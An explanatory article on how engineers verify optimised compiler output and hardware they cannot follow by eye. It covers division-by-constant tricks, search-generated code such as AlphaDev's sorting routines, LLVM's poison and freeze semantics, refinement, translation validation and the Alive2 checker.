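# How engineers verify hardware and compilers they cannot follow by intuition, and what carries over to AI

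## Why can nobody follow optimised hardware and compiled code by eye?

Verifying a chip or program means establishing that it does what it should. This requires a specification, a statement of what the system may and may not do that is precise enough to check against. Engineers can often verify a small system by reading its code or circuit diagram step by step and comparing it with the specification. This does not work for modern processors and the programs that modern compilers produce, which nearly all computing relies on, because optimisation has usually rewritten them to be faster or smaller in ways that leave no visible resemblance to what their designers had in mind.

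### Compilers and processors

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C or C++, into machine code, the binary instructions that a processor executes. It first turns the source into an intermediate representation (IR), its own internal language. Dozens of optimisation passes then rewrite the IR, each working on the output of the passes before it. One pass finds an expression that the program computes twice and keeps a single copy. Another moves a calculation out of a loop if the result never changes there. Every pass has to produce a refinement of its input, a version whose every behaviour the original allowed. Finally, the compiler picks machine instructions for the rewritten program. Engineers who inspect a compiled program read these instructions as assembly, their human-readable form. The best-known C and C++ compilers are GCC and Clang. Clang uses LLVM, a set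 of compiler parts that compilers for many other languages share.

The processor also has layers. The top layer is the instruction set architecture (ISA), which specifies what each machine instruction does to the state programs can see, mostly memory and a few dozen registers (small storage slots inside the processor). Designers describe the chip at register-transfer level (RTL), as registers and the logic between them, in a hardware language such as Verilog. Synthesis software turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires that join them. A modern processor's netlist has many millions of gates.

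Fast processors work on many instructions at once, often out of order, although under the ISA a program appears to run one instruction at a time, in order. Pipelining splits the work on each instruction into stages, so that one instruction can be finishing while others are starting. Register renaming gives each new value its own physical register, from a pool much larger than the set the ISA names, so that two unrelated calculations that use the same register name need not wait for each other. With speculation, the processor predicts which way the program will branch, runs ahead on that prediction, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. An engineer who froze such a chip in mid-calculation would find hundreds of instructions in progress, some of them on a path the program never takes.

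### Dividing by three without dividing

One small case shows what optimisation does to readability, and how an engineer can be sure of the result anyway. Take a C function whose only job is to return `x / 3`, where `x` is an unsigned 32-bit integer: a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Integer division in C drops the remainder, so 100 / 3 is 33. On a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, the compiled function looks roughly like this:

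```
mov   ecx, edi            ; copy x
mov   eax, 2863311531     ; load a constant
imul  rax, rcx            ; multiply
shr   rax, 33             ; shift right by 33 bits
```

The code here contains no division and no three. The compiler substitutes multiplication for division because it is faster. *Division by Invariant Integers using Multiplication* (Granlund and Montgomery, 1994) presented the general method when an Intel Pentium needed about 10 cycles for a multiplication and 46 for a division. All the major compilers use the method today.

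Nobody looks at 2863311531 and sees a third. The proof that it works takes a few lines of school arithmetic, though. The constant is (2^33 + 1)/3, exactly. Shifting a binary number right by 33 places divides it by 2^33 and rounds down. So before rounding, the code computes

x × (2^33 + 1) / (3 × 2^33) = x/3 + x/(3 × 2^33).

That is the right answer plus a small excess. Since x is below 2^32, the excess is below 2^32/(3 × 2^33), which is 1/6. The fractional part of x/3 is 0, 1/3 or 2/3, so adding less than 1/6 leaves it below 5/6. The sum never reaches the next whole number, so rounding it down gives the same result as rounding down x/3. The multiplication cannot overflow either, because both factors are below 2^32, so the product is below 2^64 and fits in a 64-bit register. Together, these two results show that the code is right for all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs.

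A shift of 32 places with the multiplier (2^32 + 2)/3, or 1431655766, looks just as good but gives wrong answers for some large numbers. O'Reilly's *10-8. Unsigned Division*, a section of the programmers' handbook *Hacker's Delight*, points out that the excess is now 2x/(3 × 2^32), which can be more than 1/3. When x/3 ends in 2/3, an excess that large pushes the result up to the next whole number. The multiplier gives correct answers for every x below 2^31. At x = 2,147,483,648 it returns 715,827,883, which is one too many, and from there it is wrong for every third number. That makes about 716 million wrong answers, a sixth of all inputs, yet a tester who tried the first two billion numbers in order would find none of them. The same constant works for signed integers, whose positive values stop just short of 2^31, and Granlund and Montgomery use it for that case.

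Testing could settle this question, since a modern processor can test 4.3 billion inputs in seconds. But an operation on two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, more than any machine will ever run. Intel's first Pentium chips went on sale with a division circuit that gave wrong answers for a tiny share of operand pairs, an error the company's tests had missed.

The argument, on the other hand, extends easily. Granlund and Montgomery proved that for N-bit unsigned numbers, a multiplier m with a right shift of N + k places gives the correct quotient for a divisor d whenever

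2^(N+k) ≤ m × d ≤ 2^(N+k) + 2^k.

For division by three, N is 32, k is 1, and m × d is 2^33 + 1, which is in the middle of the permitted range. A compiler that applies the theorem only has to find a multiplier m that puts m × d in that range, so it needs no separate proof for each divisor.

For other divisors, the compiled code is often harder to recognise than the code for three. Division by seven needs the multiplier (2^35 + 3)/7, which is 33 bits long and doesn't fit in a 32-bit register. Compilers have therefore multiplied by the low 32 bits alone, subtracted the result from x, halved the difference, added the result back, and shifted again. In *Optimization of 32-bit Unsigned Division by Constants on 64-bit Targets*, Mitsunari and Hoshino (2026) checked every divisor below 2^31 that is not a power of two and found that about 23% need a 33-bit multiplier. They also found that 64-bit processors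 don't need the extra steps. If the compiler shifts the constant left in advance, a single multiplication puts the answer in the upper half of a 128-bit product. In their benchmark this ran 1.67 times as fast on an Intel Xeon and 1.98 times as fast on an Apple M4. LLVM has adopted the change, so people who had learned to recognise division by seven in Clang's output now have a new pattern to learn.

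In a real program, such fragments are mixed with other code. *Multiplying our way out of division* (Godbolt, 2025) goes line by line through the compiled form of a loop that prints a number in decimal. The source repeatedly divides by ten and takes the remainder. The compiler replaces the division with a multiplication by 3435973837 and a shift of 35 places. To get the remainder, the compiled code multiplies the quotient by five, doubles it, and subtracts the result from the original number. Even the loop's exit test compares with nine, so the number ten appears nowhere in the machine code.

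### Programs that came out of a search

With division, the mathematics came before the code, but when an automatic search produces code, somebody has to work out afterwards whether it is right and why.

The early landmark is *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987), which describes a program that tries every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until it finds one that computes the same function as a given piece of code. One of its targets was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time needed nine instructions, and clever assembly programmers could do it in six, with comparisons and jumps. The superoptimiser found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps.

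It exploits the carry flag, a single bit in which the processor records an overflow from addition or a borrow in subtraction. The input x starts in register d0, and the answer ends in d1.

| Instruction | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double d0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| d1 becomes d1 − d1 − carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| d0 becomes 0 − d0 − carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
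| d1 becomes d1 + d1 + carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Doubling the number moves its sign bit into the carry. Subtracting d1 from itself erases its old value and leaves minus the carry. The negation serves only to set the carry, which it does for any nonzero number.

Even this explanation fails for one input, the most negative 32-bit number, −2^31. Doubling it gives zero, because its only nonzero bit falls off the end. By the explanation above, negating zero should leave the carry clear, which would make the final answer −2. The code in fact returns the correct −1, because the preceding subtraction also leaves the carry set, and the negation subtracts that carry from zero and borrows. So the program is right on this input for a different reason than on the others. Massalin's tests would not have caught a mistake there, because they covered only a few hand-picked values and then every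 number from −1024 to 1024.

Massalin had begun with a stricter check, which reduced both programs to Boolean formulas and compared them, but it could handle only 40 candidate programs a second. Running candidates on test inputs raised that to 50,000, so he dropped the formulas and inspected the programs that passed by hand. He reported that he had yet to find a wrong one. That is reassuring for programs of four to thirteen instructions, but it depended on a person understanding each result, which soon becomes impossible as programs get longer. The search time also grows exponentially with program length, and twelve instructions already took several hours. The programs it found were still useful to ordinary compilers, and Granlund and Kenner (1992) adopted the technique for GCC in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*.

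In 2023 Google DeepMind applied a learned search to the same problem. Its system, AlphaDev, built sorting routines one instruction at a time, as moves in a game, and received a reward for correct output and for speed. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. The human version has a step that computes the smallest of three values A, B and C, and AlphaDev saves an instruction by computing only the smaller of A and B.

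The fragment works only because an earlier part of the routine has put B and C in order. B is therefore never larger than C when the fragment runs, so the smaller of A and B is the smallest of all three. Without that earlier step, the fragment would be a bug. Given 3, 2 and 1, it outputs 2, 2 and 3, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the move "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". A reviewer who checked the fragment line by line, without knowing what came before it, would have been right to reject it.

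Testing can cover every case here, because the behaviour of a routine that only compares and moves its inputs depends only on their order, and three numbers have just thirteen possible orders, including ties. LLVM's C++ library adopted the new routines, which made sorting up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements.

Searches that don't use machine learning also produce strange code. Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, found such routines with a well-designed exhaustive search on an ordinary notebook computer, about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev had on a cluster of Google's AI chips. Any search that scores programs only on correctness and speed can be expected to produce code like this, because readability doesn't affect the score.

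### Circuits that came out of a search

Google has also used AI to optimise its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains and runs AI models. It used AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, which uses language models to propose changes to code and automatic scoring to choose which changes to build on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, describes a rewrite of the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit used in matrix multiplication. The rewrite removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, which engineers had already heavily optimised. The gain was modest because Google's synthesis software had independently found the same saving at a later stage of the design.

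Google DeepMind made a larger claim a year later. In its *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon of the next TPU. The announcement describes neither the circuit nor the checks it went through, so Dean's word is the only evidence it gives that the circuit was counterintuitive. In the 2025 case, the rewrite had to pass verification before Google would build it into a chip.

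Verification was possible because AlphaEvolve wrote the design in Verilog. However odd the design, it was still a digital circuit, and there is an exact mathematical description of what a digital circuit computes. An experiment from the 1990s shows what a search can produce when its designs don't have to behave as digital circuits.

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and wiring a user can reconfigure by loading new bits. The circuit had 100 cells and no clock, even though the tones' periods are some five orders of magnitude longer than the few nanoseconds a cell takes to respond. Thompson started with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string in turn configured the real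 chip and was scored by how much the output voltage differed between the two tones. The best strings supplied the next generation, with some recombination and mutation. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, and after about 4,100 of them the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson then fixed cells at constant values one at a time, keeping each change if performance held up, until only 32 cells that mattered were left. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. One did not send its result anywhere, yet fixing its value made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. He concluded that the circuit used its gates as the small analogue amplifiers they physically are, rather than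 to perform logic.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output began to flicker. When he moved the best configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although 100 more generations restored it.

Thompson had this circuit's complete 1,800-bit description, but it did not explain the behaviour. A proof about the netlist would have been worthless, because the unconnected cells are irrelevant under the rules of digital logic but affected how the real chip behaved. Thompson observed that human designers avoid this problem by dividing a system into parts, limiting how the parts may interact, and imposing constraints such as a common clock, which makes the system somewhat less efficient. Those restrictions also make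 the methods in the rest of this subject possible. As long as the gates behave as gates, an engineer can establish what a circuit computes without any intuition for why it is shaped as it is.

### Solvers, proof assistants and neural networks

Arguments like the one for division by three are short enough to do by hand. For real compilers and chips, engineers leave most of the reasoning to two kinds of software.

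A SAT solver takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy it or shows that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain things like integers and arrays. An engineer can use either solver to search for a 32-bit x on which the multiply-and-shift code differs from x / 3. If the solver shows that no such x exists, the code is proved correct for every input. With the faulty multiplier, the solver would instead return a failing input, such as 2,147,483,648.

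A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, lets a person or another program write a formal proof, and its small core, the kernel, checks every step. It can handle statements far beyond a solver's reach, such as a claim about every program a compiler might receive, but someone has to supply the proof. AI systems increasingly do this. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write faster versions of existing functions, along with Lean proofs that the old and new versions agree on every input.

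A neural network is a long formula that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps. Training sets the constants in that formula, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs on a large set of examples score well. The weights are not translated from a written program, and there is no argument for their values like the one for 2863311531. For most tasks people give neural networks, nobody has written a specification to check the network against.

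## What counts as correct when an optimised version may behave differently?

The obvious standard for an optimised program is that it gives the same result as the original on every input. The multiply-and-shift code for division by three meets that standard, but many ordinary compiler steps don't, because the original doesn't specify the result in some cases and the compiler has to choose one.

Addition in C works this way, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*. When a program adds two variables of type `int`, C guarantees the mathematical sum only within a range that the compiler's developers choose, and that range need only cover −32,767 to 32,767. In the LLVM IR that Clang produces, the range is −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. In the final machine code, every sum has a definite result, because one that is too large wraps around to a negative number. Each translation is correct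 even though the three versions are not equal. The reverse translations would be errors, because a program that depended on wraparound would lose it.

This one-way relation is called refinement. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines it as requiring that, on every input, the new version's behaviours be a subset of those the original allowed. *A Validated Semantics for LLVM IR* (Lee, 2021) describes a program with two threads, one of which prints 1 while the other prints 2. The original allows either order. A compiled version that always prints 2 first is a refinement, although it has lost one of the two behaviours. A version that prints 2 twice is not a refinement, because the original never allowed that output.

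If B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A. A compiler is therefore correct from end to end if each of its passes is correct.

### What undefined behaviour permits

Compilers get the most freedom from undefined behaviour, the cases for which a language sets no requirement, because they may assume these cases never happen. LLVM's IR has two kinds. Immediate undefined behaviour covers operations that crash on most processors, such as dividing by zero or reading through a null pointer. Milder errors, such as signed overflow, produce a special value called poison. Most calculations with a poison input give a poison result. Poison causes immediate undefined behaviour only when the program uses it where it needs a definite value, for example as a divisor.

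The milder grade exists because optimisers move code. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that stores `x + 1` in each of the first `n` elements of an array. The sum never changes, so calculating it once, before the loop starts, would save work. But if `n` is zero, the original program never does the addition. If overflow were immediate undefined behaviour, moving the addition would break a program that worked when `n` was zero and `x` was at its maximum. With poison, the early addition produces a bad value that the program never uses.

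For a function before an optimisation (the source) and after it (the target), Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, spell out refinement in three cases:

| On a given input, the source | The target |
|---|---|
| has immediate undefined behaviour | may do anything |
| returns poison | may return poison or any value, but must not have immediate undefined behaviour |
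| returns an ordinary value | must return the same value, without immediate undefined behaviour |

If a function can also change memory, a similar comparison applies to the memory it leaves behind.

Lopes and Regehr illustrate the first row with a function that divides x by y. A rewritten version returns 8888 if y is zero and otherwise divides as before. This optimisation is legal, though useless, because the original function's behaviour is undefined when y is zero, so any result is allowed. The reverse replacement is illegal because callers could rely on getting 8888.

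Undefined behaviour allows a compiler to change even what the program did before the error. LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour describes a function that prints a message and then reaches immediate undefined behaviour. The optimiser may delete the print call as well, provided the call is certain to return. This can be very confusing for programmers who add a print statement to track down a crash.

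### When is x + 1 greater than x?

A compiler may replace the C expression `x + 1 > x` with `true` if `x` is a signed integer. The comparison is true for every `x` except the maximum, 2,147,483,647, where the addition overflows. In LLVM's IR, the overflowed sum is poison, and so is the result of comparing it with anything. Under the second row of the table, the target may return any value in place of poison, including `true`.

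If an overflowing sum were an arbitrary integer, `true` would be the wrong result for the comparison, because no 32-bit signed integer is greater than 2,147,483,647. Lee, Kim and colleagues use a slightly more general version of this argument, about `a + b > a`, to explain why LLVM has poison as well as the older undef, which stands for any value of its type.

For unsigned integers the same replacement is a bug. Unsigned addition wraps around by definition, so there is no undefined case to exploit. In 8-bit arithmetic, 255 + 1 is 0, and 0 is not greater than 255. The source returns an ordinary `false` and the target returns `true`, which violates the third row. (C converts 8-bit variables to `int` before adding them, so a C programmer would see this failure with a 32-bit `unsigned int` at 4,294,967,295.)

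The rule for signed overflow surprises some programmers. A programmer who writes `if (x + 1 < x)` to detect overflow may find that the compiler has removed the test, because the condition can never be true without overflow. The compiled program then doesn't check for overflow, even though the compiler is correct by the definition of refinement.

### Repairing a logical "and"

Suppose a C program contains the condition `ok && x + 1 > y`. C evaluates the right-hand side only if `ok` is true. An optimiser often calculates both sides to avoid a branch, which it can express in LLVM's IR as `select a, b, false`. This gives b if a is true, and false otherwise. It has the same truth table as "a and b", and a plain "and" is easier for later passes to work with, so for years LLVM replaced the `select` with an "and".

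The truth table leaves out poison. `select` ignores the option it doesn't choose, whereas `and` gives poison if either input is poison. If `ok` is false and `x` is at its maximum, the original returns false and the optimised version returns poison. A program that then branches on the result has immediate undefined behaviour, although the C code was legal.

The `freeze` instruction repairs this. Given an ordinary value, it returns that value. Given poison, it picks an arbitrary ordinary value, and everything that uses the result of that `freeze` gets the same one. The correct replacement is "a and freeze(b)":

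| a | b | select a, b, false | a and b | a and freeze(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | poison | false | **poison** | false |
| true | poison | poison | poison | true or false |
| poison | anything | poison | poison | poison |

The bold entry is the only violation. In the first row, `freeze` may return true or false, but combining either value with false using `and` gives false. In the second row, the new version is more definite than the original, which refinement allows. When a and b are both ordinary values, all three expressions give the same result.

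The freeze instruction itself adds little overhead, but as Lopes and Regehr point out in *Alive2 Part 2*, it can interfere with other optimisations, particularly in loops. For this case, LLVM's developers mostly stopped making the substitution instead. They kept it where b can be poison only if a is poison too, because then the bad row never occurs. Other parts of the compiler recognised "and" but not the equivalent `select`, so Lee and his collaborators needed about 20 patches before the unsafe version was removed in May 2021.

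### Two optimisations that could not both be right

The mistake with "and" broke a rule that engineers could at least state. Lee, Kim and colleagues found a deeper problem when they tried to define LLVM's IR precisely enough for verification tools. LLVM performed two textbook optimisations whose correctness depended on contradictory rules about what happens when a program branches on poison.

Loop unswitching takes a test that never changes out of a loop:

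```
while (c) {                 if (c2) { while (c) foo(); }
  if (c2) foo();      →     else    { while (c) bar(); }
  else    bar();
}
```

If the loop runs zero times, the original never branches on `c2`, but the new version still does. So if `c2` is poison, unswitching is safe only when branching on poison is harmless, meaning the program takes one branch or the other.

Global value numbering looks for expressions that must be equal and keeps one of them:

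```
t = x + 1;                  t = x + 1;
if (t == y) {         →     if (t == y) {
  w = x + 1;                  foo(y);
  foo(w);                   }
}
```

Inside the braces `t`, `w` and `y` are all equal, so the compiler passes `y` to `foo` and saves an addition. But suppose `y` is poison and `x + 1` is an ordinary number, which makes the comparison poison. If a branch on poison can go either way, the program may enter the braces, where the original passes a number to `foo` and the new version passes poison, so the new version isn't a refinement. The optimisation is safe only if branching on poison is immediate undefined behaviour, because then the original's behaviour is already undefined and the new version may do anything.

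| Branching on poison is | Loop unswitching | Global value numbering |
|---|---|---|
| an arbitrary choice | correct | wrong |
| immediate undefined behaviour | wrong | correct |

Each optimisation was correct under its own rule, so nobody could fix the problem by finding a faulty line of code. Together, the optimisations could turn a legal program into wrong machine code, and Lee, Kim and colleagues cite bug reports of this happening. LLVM's developers had usually dealt with such problems one at a time, when someone demonstrated a miscompiled program, without resolving the underlying conflict between the rules.

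`select` was in a similar state. Lopes, Lee and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings for it when poison is involved, and found several of them in use in different parts of LLVM. A table in their slides for the *Alive2* talk shows which of six kinds of compiler optimisation are valid under each of the five meanings. None is valid under all five.

The proposal was to make branching on poison immediate undefined behaviour, add `freeze`, and remove undef. Global value numbering is then correct without changes, and loop unswitching becomes correct if the compiler tests `freeze(c2)` instead of `c2`. In a prototype, speed on a standard set of benchmark programs changed by no more than 1.6% in either direction, and `freeze` typically made up about one in 2,000 IR instructions.

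LLVM adopted the plan slowly. Lee reports that LLVM added `freeze` in November 2019 and that the language reference now makes branching on poison undefined. A first attempt to fix loop unswitching in early 2020 slowed programs down, so the developers reverted it. They were still working on a replacement in August 2021. LLVM's manual now presents the version with `freeze` as the correct one. It also marks undef as deprecated except for reading uninitialised memory, where the developers don't yet have an alternative.

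The same choice arises in other compilers. Lee thinks Microsoft's C++ compiler probably has similar inconsistencies. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has a value much like poison and treats branching on it as undefined behaviour, so it does not perform loop unswitching.

### The contract for processors

Once the compiler has turned the IR into machine instructions, the ISA becomes the specification. It defines many behaviours that C and LLVM leave open. For instance, division by zero raises an exception on an Intel or AMD processor but returns zero on a 64-bit Arm processor. Shifting a 32-bit number by 33 places gives poison in LLVM's IR because processors handle it differently. On Intel and AMD chips, it is the same as shifting by one place.

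For the chip's designers, the ISA is what the hardware has to refine. It specifies only the visible result of running the instructions in order, and the designers can choose how to produce that result. Suppose an instruction tries to read from a forbidden address when the processor has already calculated the results of twenty later instructions. The processor has to discard those results, so that the operating system finds the registers exactly as they were just before the faulty instruction. The ISA doesn't specify whether the chip may do this extra work. It also generally doesn't specify how long an instruction takes or what it leaves in the processor's caches, an omission that the Spectre attacks exploited.

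An ISA can also allow several outcomes. Suppose two memory locations both hold 0, and each of two processor cores writes 1 to a different location and then reads the other one. If the instructions ran one at a time, with each core's in program order, at least one core would read 1. Intel, AMD and Arm all allow both cores to read 0, because a core may hold its write in a queue while it does the read. A chip on which this never happens is also correct, since its behaviours are a subset of the permitted ones.

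Hardware has undefined cases too. On the AVR32 processor, an 8 KB memory region must start at an address whose lowest 13 bits are zero. Any other starting address results in "UNDEFINED behaviour", according to the manual, which Lee, Kim and colleagues quote. The chip's designers don't have to detect the mistake or respond to it in any particular way.

### Where specifications come from

Refinement compares a system with a specification, so a verification result can be no better than the specification. Engineers get specifications from three main sources, which go wrong in different ways.

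Engineers usually take the definition of correct behaviour from a written standard, such as the C standard, LLVM's language reference or a processor manual. People can read and debate a standard, but its prose can be vague, incomplete or contradictory. For example, Chobbes reported in *Issue 122532*, on LLVM's bug tracker, that the language reference contradicts itself about undef. One passage lets a branch on an undefined condition go either way, and a later one makes that branch undefined behaviour. Gaps can also last for years. Eight years after the work on branches, developers proposed a change to LLVM's *LangRef* (2025) that would have added a rule for storing poison in memory.

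A formal model states the same rules in mathematics or executable code. Arm publishes one for its processors. The people who write a formal model have to decide every case it covers, which is how the conflict over branches came to light, but they may decide a case differently from the people who own the language. Lee describes an example involving an LLVM instruction that builds a list of numbers by picking elements from two other lists. In his team's model, poison spread to the result when one of the positions to pick from was undefined, so they reported several optimisations as bugs. After some discussion, LLVM's developers decided that poison should not spread there, so the model had to change.

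The third source is an older or simpler implementation. When a compiler optimises a program, the unoptimised version serves as the specification. Chip designers can compare a fast processor with a plain simulator that executes one instruction at a time. An implementation is convenient for testing because it gives an answer for every input it can run. But its bugs and accidental behaviours also become requirements. If the reference is the division function that returns 8888, an ordinary division instruction fails the comparison, even if nobody wanted 8888.

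When two of these sources disagree, someone has to decide which one to change, and it isn't always the code. LLVM has a label, `nonnull`, for function arguments that are never null pointers. The language reference said that passing a null pointer to such an argument was immediate undefined behaviour, but LLVM's optimiser attached the label to pointers that might be poison, which can turn into anything, including null. Lee's team noticed the conflict while building *Alive2*, which uses an SMT solver to look for inputs on which refinement fails. They proposed treating a null pointer passed to such an argument as poison instead. The developers agreed, and the team corrected both the manual and the optimisations that broke the new rule. Lopes, Lee and colleagues don't require LLVM to follow their model of it, but they write that "we do insist that it conforms to some semantics".

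## How is a single compilation checked without trusting the compiler?

LLVM contains about 2.6 million lines of C++, and Lopes and colleagues consider it impractical to prove them all correct. But someone who compiles a program only needs that one translation to be right. Translation validation checks, after each compiler run, that the output refines the input. The compiler itself doesn't have to be proved correct, and its bugs matter only if they affect the program being compiled.

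Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed the method in *Translation Validation* (1998) as an alternative to proving a compiler correct in advance. They worried that having to redo the proof after every change to the compiler, however small, discourages improvements.

Their validator has two parts. An analyser compares the two programs and, if the translation is correct, writes a detailed proof. A much simpler proof checker then checks that proof. The analyser can be as complicated as it needs to be, because the checker will reject a faulty proof. If the analyser can't match the programs, it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which they behave differently.

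### Why checking is easier than proving the optimiser

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. A validator's problem is easier because its designers know roughly how the second program was produced from the first. Pnueli and his co-authors worked on a compiler that translates SIGNAL, a language for systems that respond continuously to their inputs, into C. Each C program it generates is an endless loop, and each pass through the loop carries out one step of the SIGNAL program. Partway through a pass, the C variables are only partly updated and don't match any state of the SIGNAL program. They match again at the same place near the end of every pass, so the validator compares the programs only there.

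A validator can also ignore how the compiler produced its output. Compilers use elaborate heuristics to decide which variables to keep in registers, and a proof of the compiler would have to cover every assignment those heuristics could produce. The validator only has to confirm that each instruction in one particular output reads the right value.

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to GCC, comparing the IR before and after each optimisation pass. One of his examples, in simplified form, replaces a multiplication inside a loop with an addition:

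```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)          r = 3;
  a[i] = g * i + 3;        →     for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
                                   a[i] = r;
                                   r = r + g;
                                 }
```

The validator needs an equation that links the two programs at the top of each pass through the loop, in this case r = g × i + 3. The equation holds at the start, when i is 0 and r is 3. If it holds at the top of one pass, both programs store the same number in the array during that pass. Then i goes up by one and r goes up by g. Since g × i + 3 + g equals g × (i + 1) + 3, the equation also holds for the next pass. By induction, the two loops store the same numbers however many times they run.

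Necula calls a set of such equations, attached to matching points in the two programs, a simulation relation. A compiler could supply this relation along with its output, but his validator infers it by matching the branches of the two programs and then solving for the equations.

The argument also holds only if storing a number in the array never changes g. A store could change g if i ran past the end of the array, but GCC assumes that this doesn't happen. The validator has to make the same assumption, or it would reject a legal optimisation.

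The whole validator was 10,500 lines of code, about as long as one typical GCC pass. Necula ran it while compiling GCC itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). Checking a pass took about four times as long as running the pass.

### What a rejection shows

If Necula's validator couldn't solve an equation, GCC might have made a mistake, or the validator might have lacked a rule of algebra or misidentified how the branches had changed. When the validator checked the compilation of GCC, it left unsolved 0.01% of the equations for instruction scheduling, which only reorders instructions, and 3.5% of those for common subexpression elimination, which removes repeated calculations. With some optimisations, about one function in ten raised a false alarm.

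Necula also tried the validator on programs known to trigger two bugs in an older GCC, one in register allocation and one in loop unrolling. The validator flagged both, but it also raised three false alarms on the loop-unrolling program, which was only 100 lines long. A developer hunting for compiler bugs has to investigate every alarm by hand, but someone who just wants a correct program can keep the unoptimised version whenever the validator rejects the optimised one, losing speed but not correctness.

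If the validator is correct, its acceptance means that this output refines this input. Acceptance does not show that the compiler will translate the next program correctly, or that the source code does what its author wanted.

### How Alive2 finds a proof or a counterexample

Alive2 takes a source and a target function in LLVM's IR and leaves most of the reasoning to an SMT solver. The target can come from a compiler, a person or a language model.

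Alive2 first translates each function into a formula. It represents each value as a pair, with an expression for the ordinary value and a true-or-false flag for poison. Another flag records whether the function has reached immediate undefined behaviour. Where two branches meet, the formula selects one value if the condition holds and the other if it doesn't.

Alive2 then gives both formulas the same input and uses the solver Z3 to search for an input on which the target breaks refinement. It splits this search into smaller queries. One looks for an input on which only the target has immediate undefined behaviour, another for an input on which only the target returns poison, and a third for an input on which both functions return ordinary values that differ. Other queries cover undef and memory. An input that satisfies any query is a counterexample. If Z3 shows that none exists for any query,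 the optimisation is correct for these two functions, within the limits of the encoding.

Take the rewrite of `x * 2 / 2` to `x`, where `x` is an 8-bit signed integer, from −128 to 127. Suppose first that multiplication wraps around on overflow. The divisor is 2, so division by zero can't occur, and nothing is poison unless x is. That leaves the query about ordinary values:

Is there an x for which (2x, wrapped to 8 bits) / 2 ≠ x?

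The source and target give different results when x is 64. The source doubles x to 128, which wraps to −128, then halves that and returns −64. The target returns 64, so the rewrite is wrong. It fails for every x above 63 or below −64, which is 128 of the 256 possible inputs.

Now suppose the multiplication carries LLVM's `nsw` flag, for "no signed wrap", which makes an overflowing result poison. When x is 64 the source returns poison, and the target may return anything in its place, including 64. The query therefore gains a condition:

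Is there an x for which 2x does not overflow, and 2x / 2 ≠ x?

No such x exists. Doubling x moves every bit one place to the left and drops the top bit. Halving the result moves every bit back and fills the top place with a copy of the bit next to it. Only the top bit can change, and it changes exactly when the top two bits of x differ, which is also exactly when doubling overflows. A counterexample would need the top bit to change without an overflow, which cannot happen, so the rewrite is correct.

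The same argument works for any number of bits.

### What Alive2 found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite. LLVM already passed nearly all of these tests, but they only check that the optimised code contains the text the test's author expected. If the author mistakenly expected the same wrong code that the optimiser produces, the test passes.

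Alive2 raised 121 alarms. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that are meant to fail when an outside tool runs them, and LLVM's developers already knew about some of the others. The team reported 47 new bugs, of which 28 had been fixed by publication, seven of them with the team's own patches. The work also led to eight patches to LLVM's language reference, which was sometimes unclear about the correct behaviour.

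One of the bugs came from adding four numbers in a different order. The source computed ((a + b) + c) + d, and the target computed (a + c) + (b + d), which is faster because the processor can compute both sums in parentheses at once. Both kept the `nsw` flag on every addition. With 8-bit values of 100, −100, 100 and −100, the source's additions give 0, 100 and 0, and none of them overflows. The target begins with 100 + 100, which overflows, so it returns poison where the source returned 0. The fix was to drop the flag from the new additions, so that they wrap around and the final answer is 0 again.

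Unlike Necula, the team aimed for no false alarms. When Alive2 meets a feature it doesn't support, it either skips the function or treats the feature's effect as unknown and withholds any alarm that depends on it, so it misses some real bugs. The team tested it on 36 bugs picked at random from those other people had reported, and it caught 29. Five of the seven misses came from a simplification in how Alive2 models the effect of function calls on memory. The other two involved loops.

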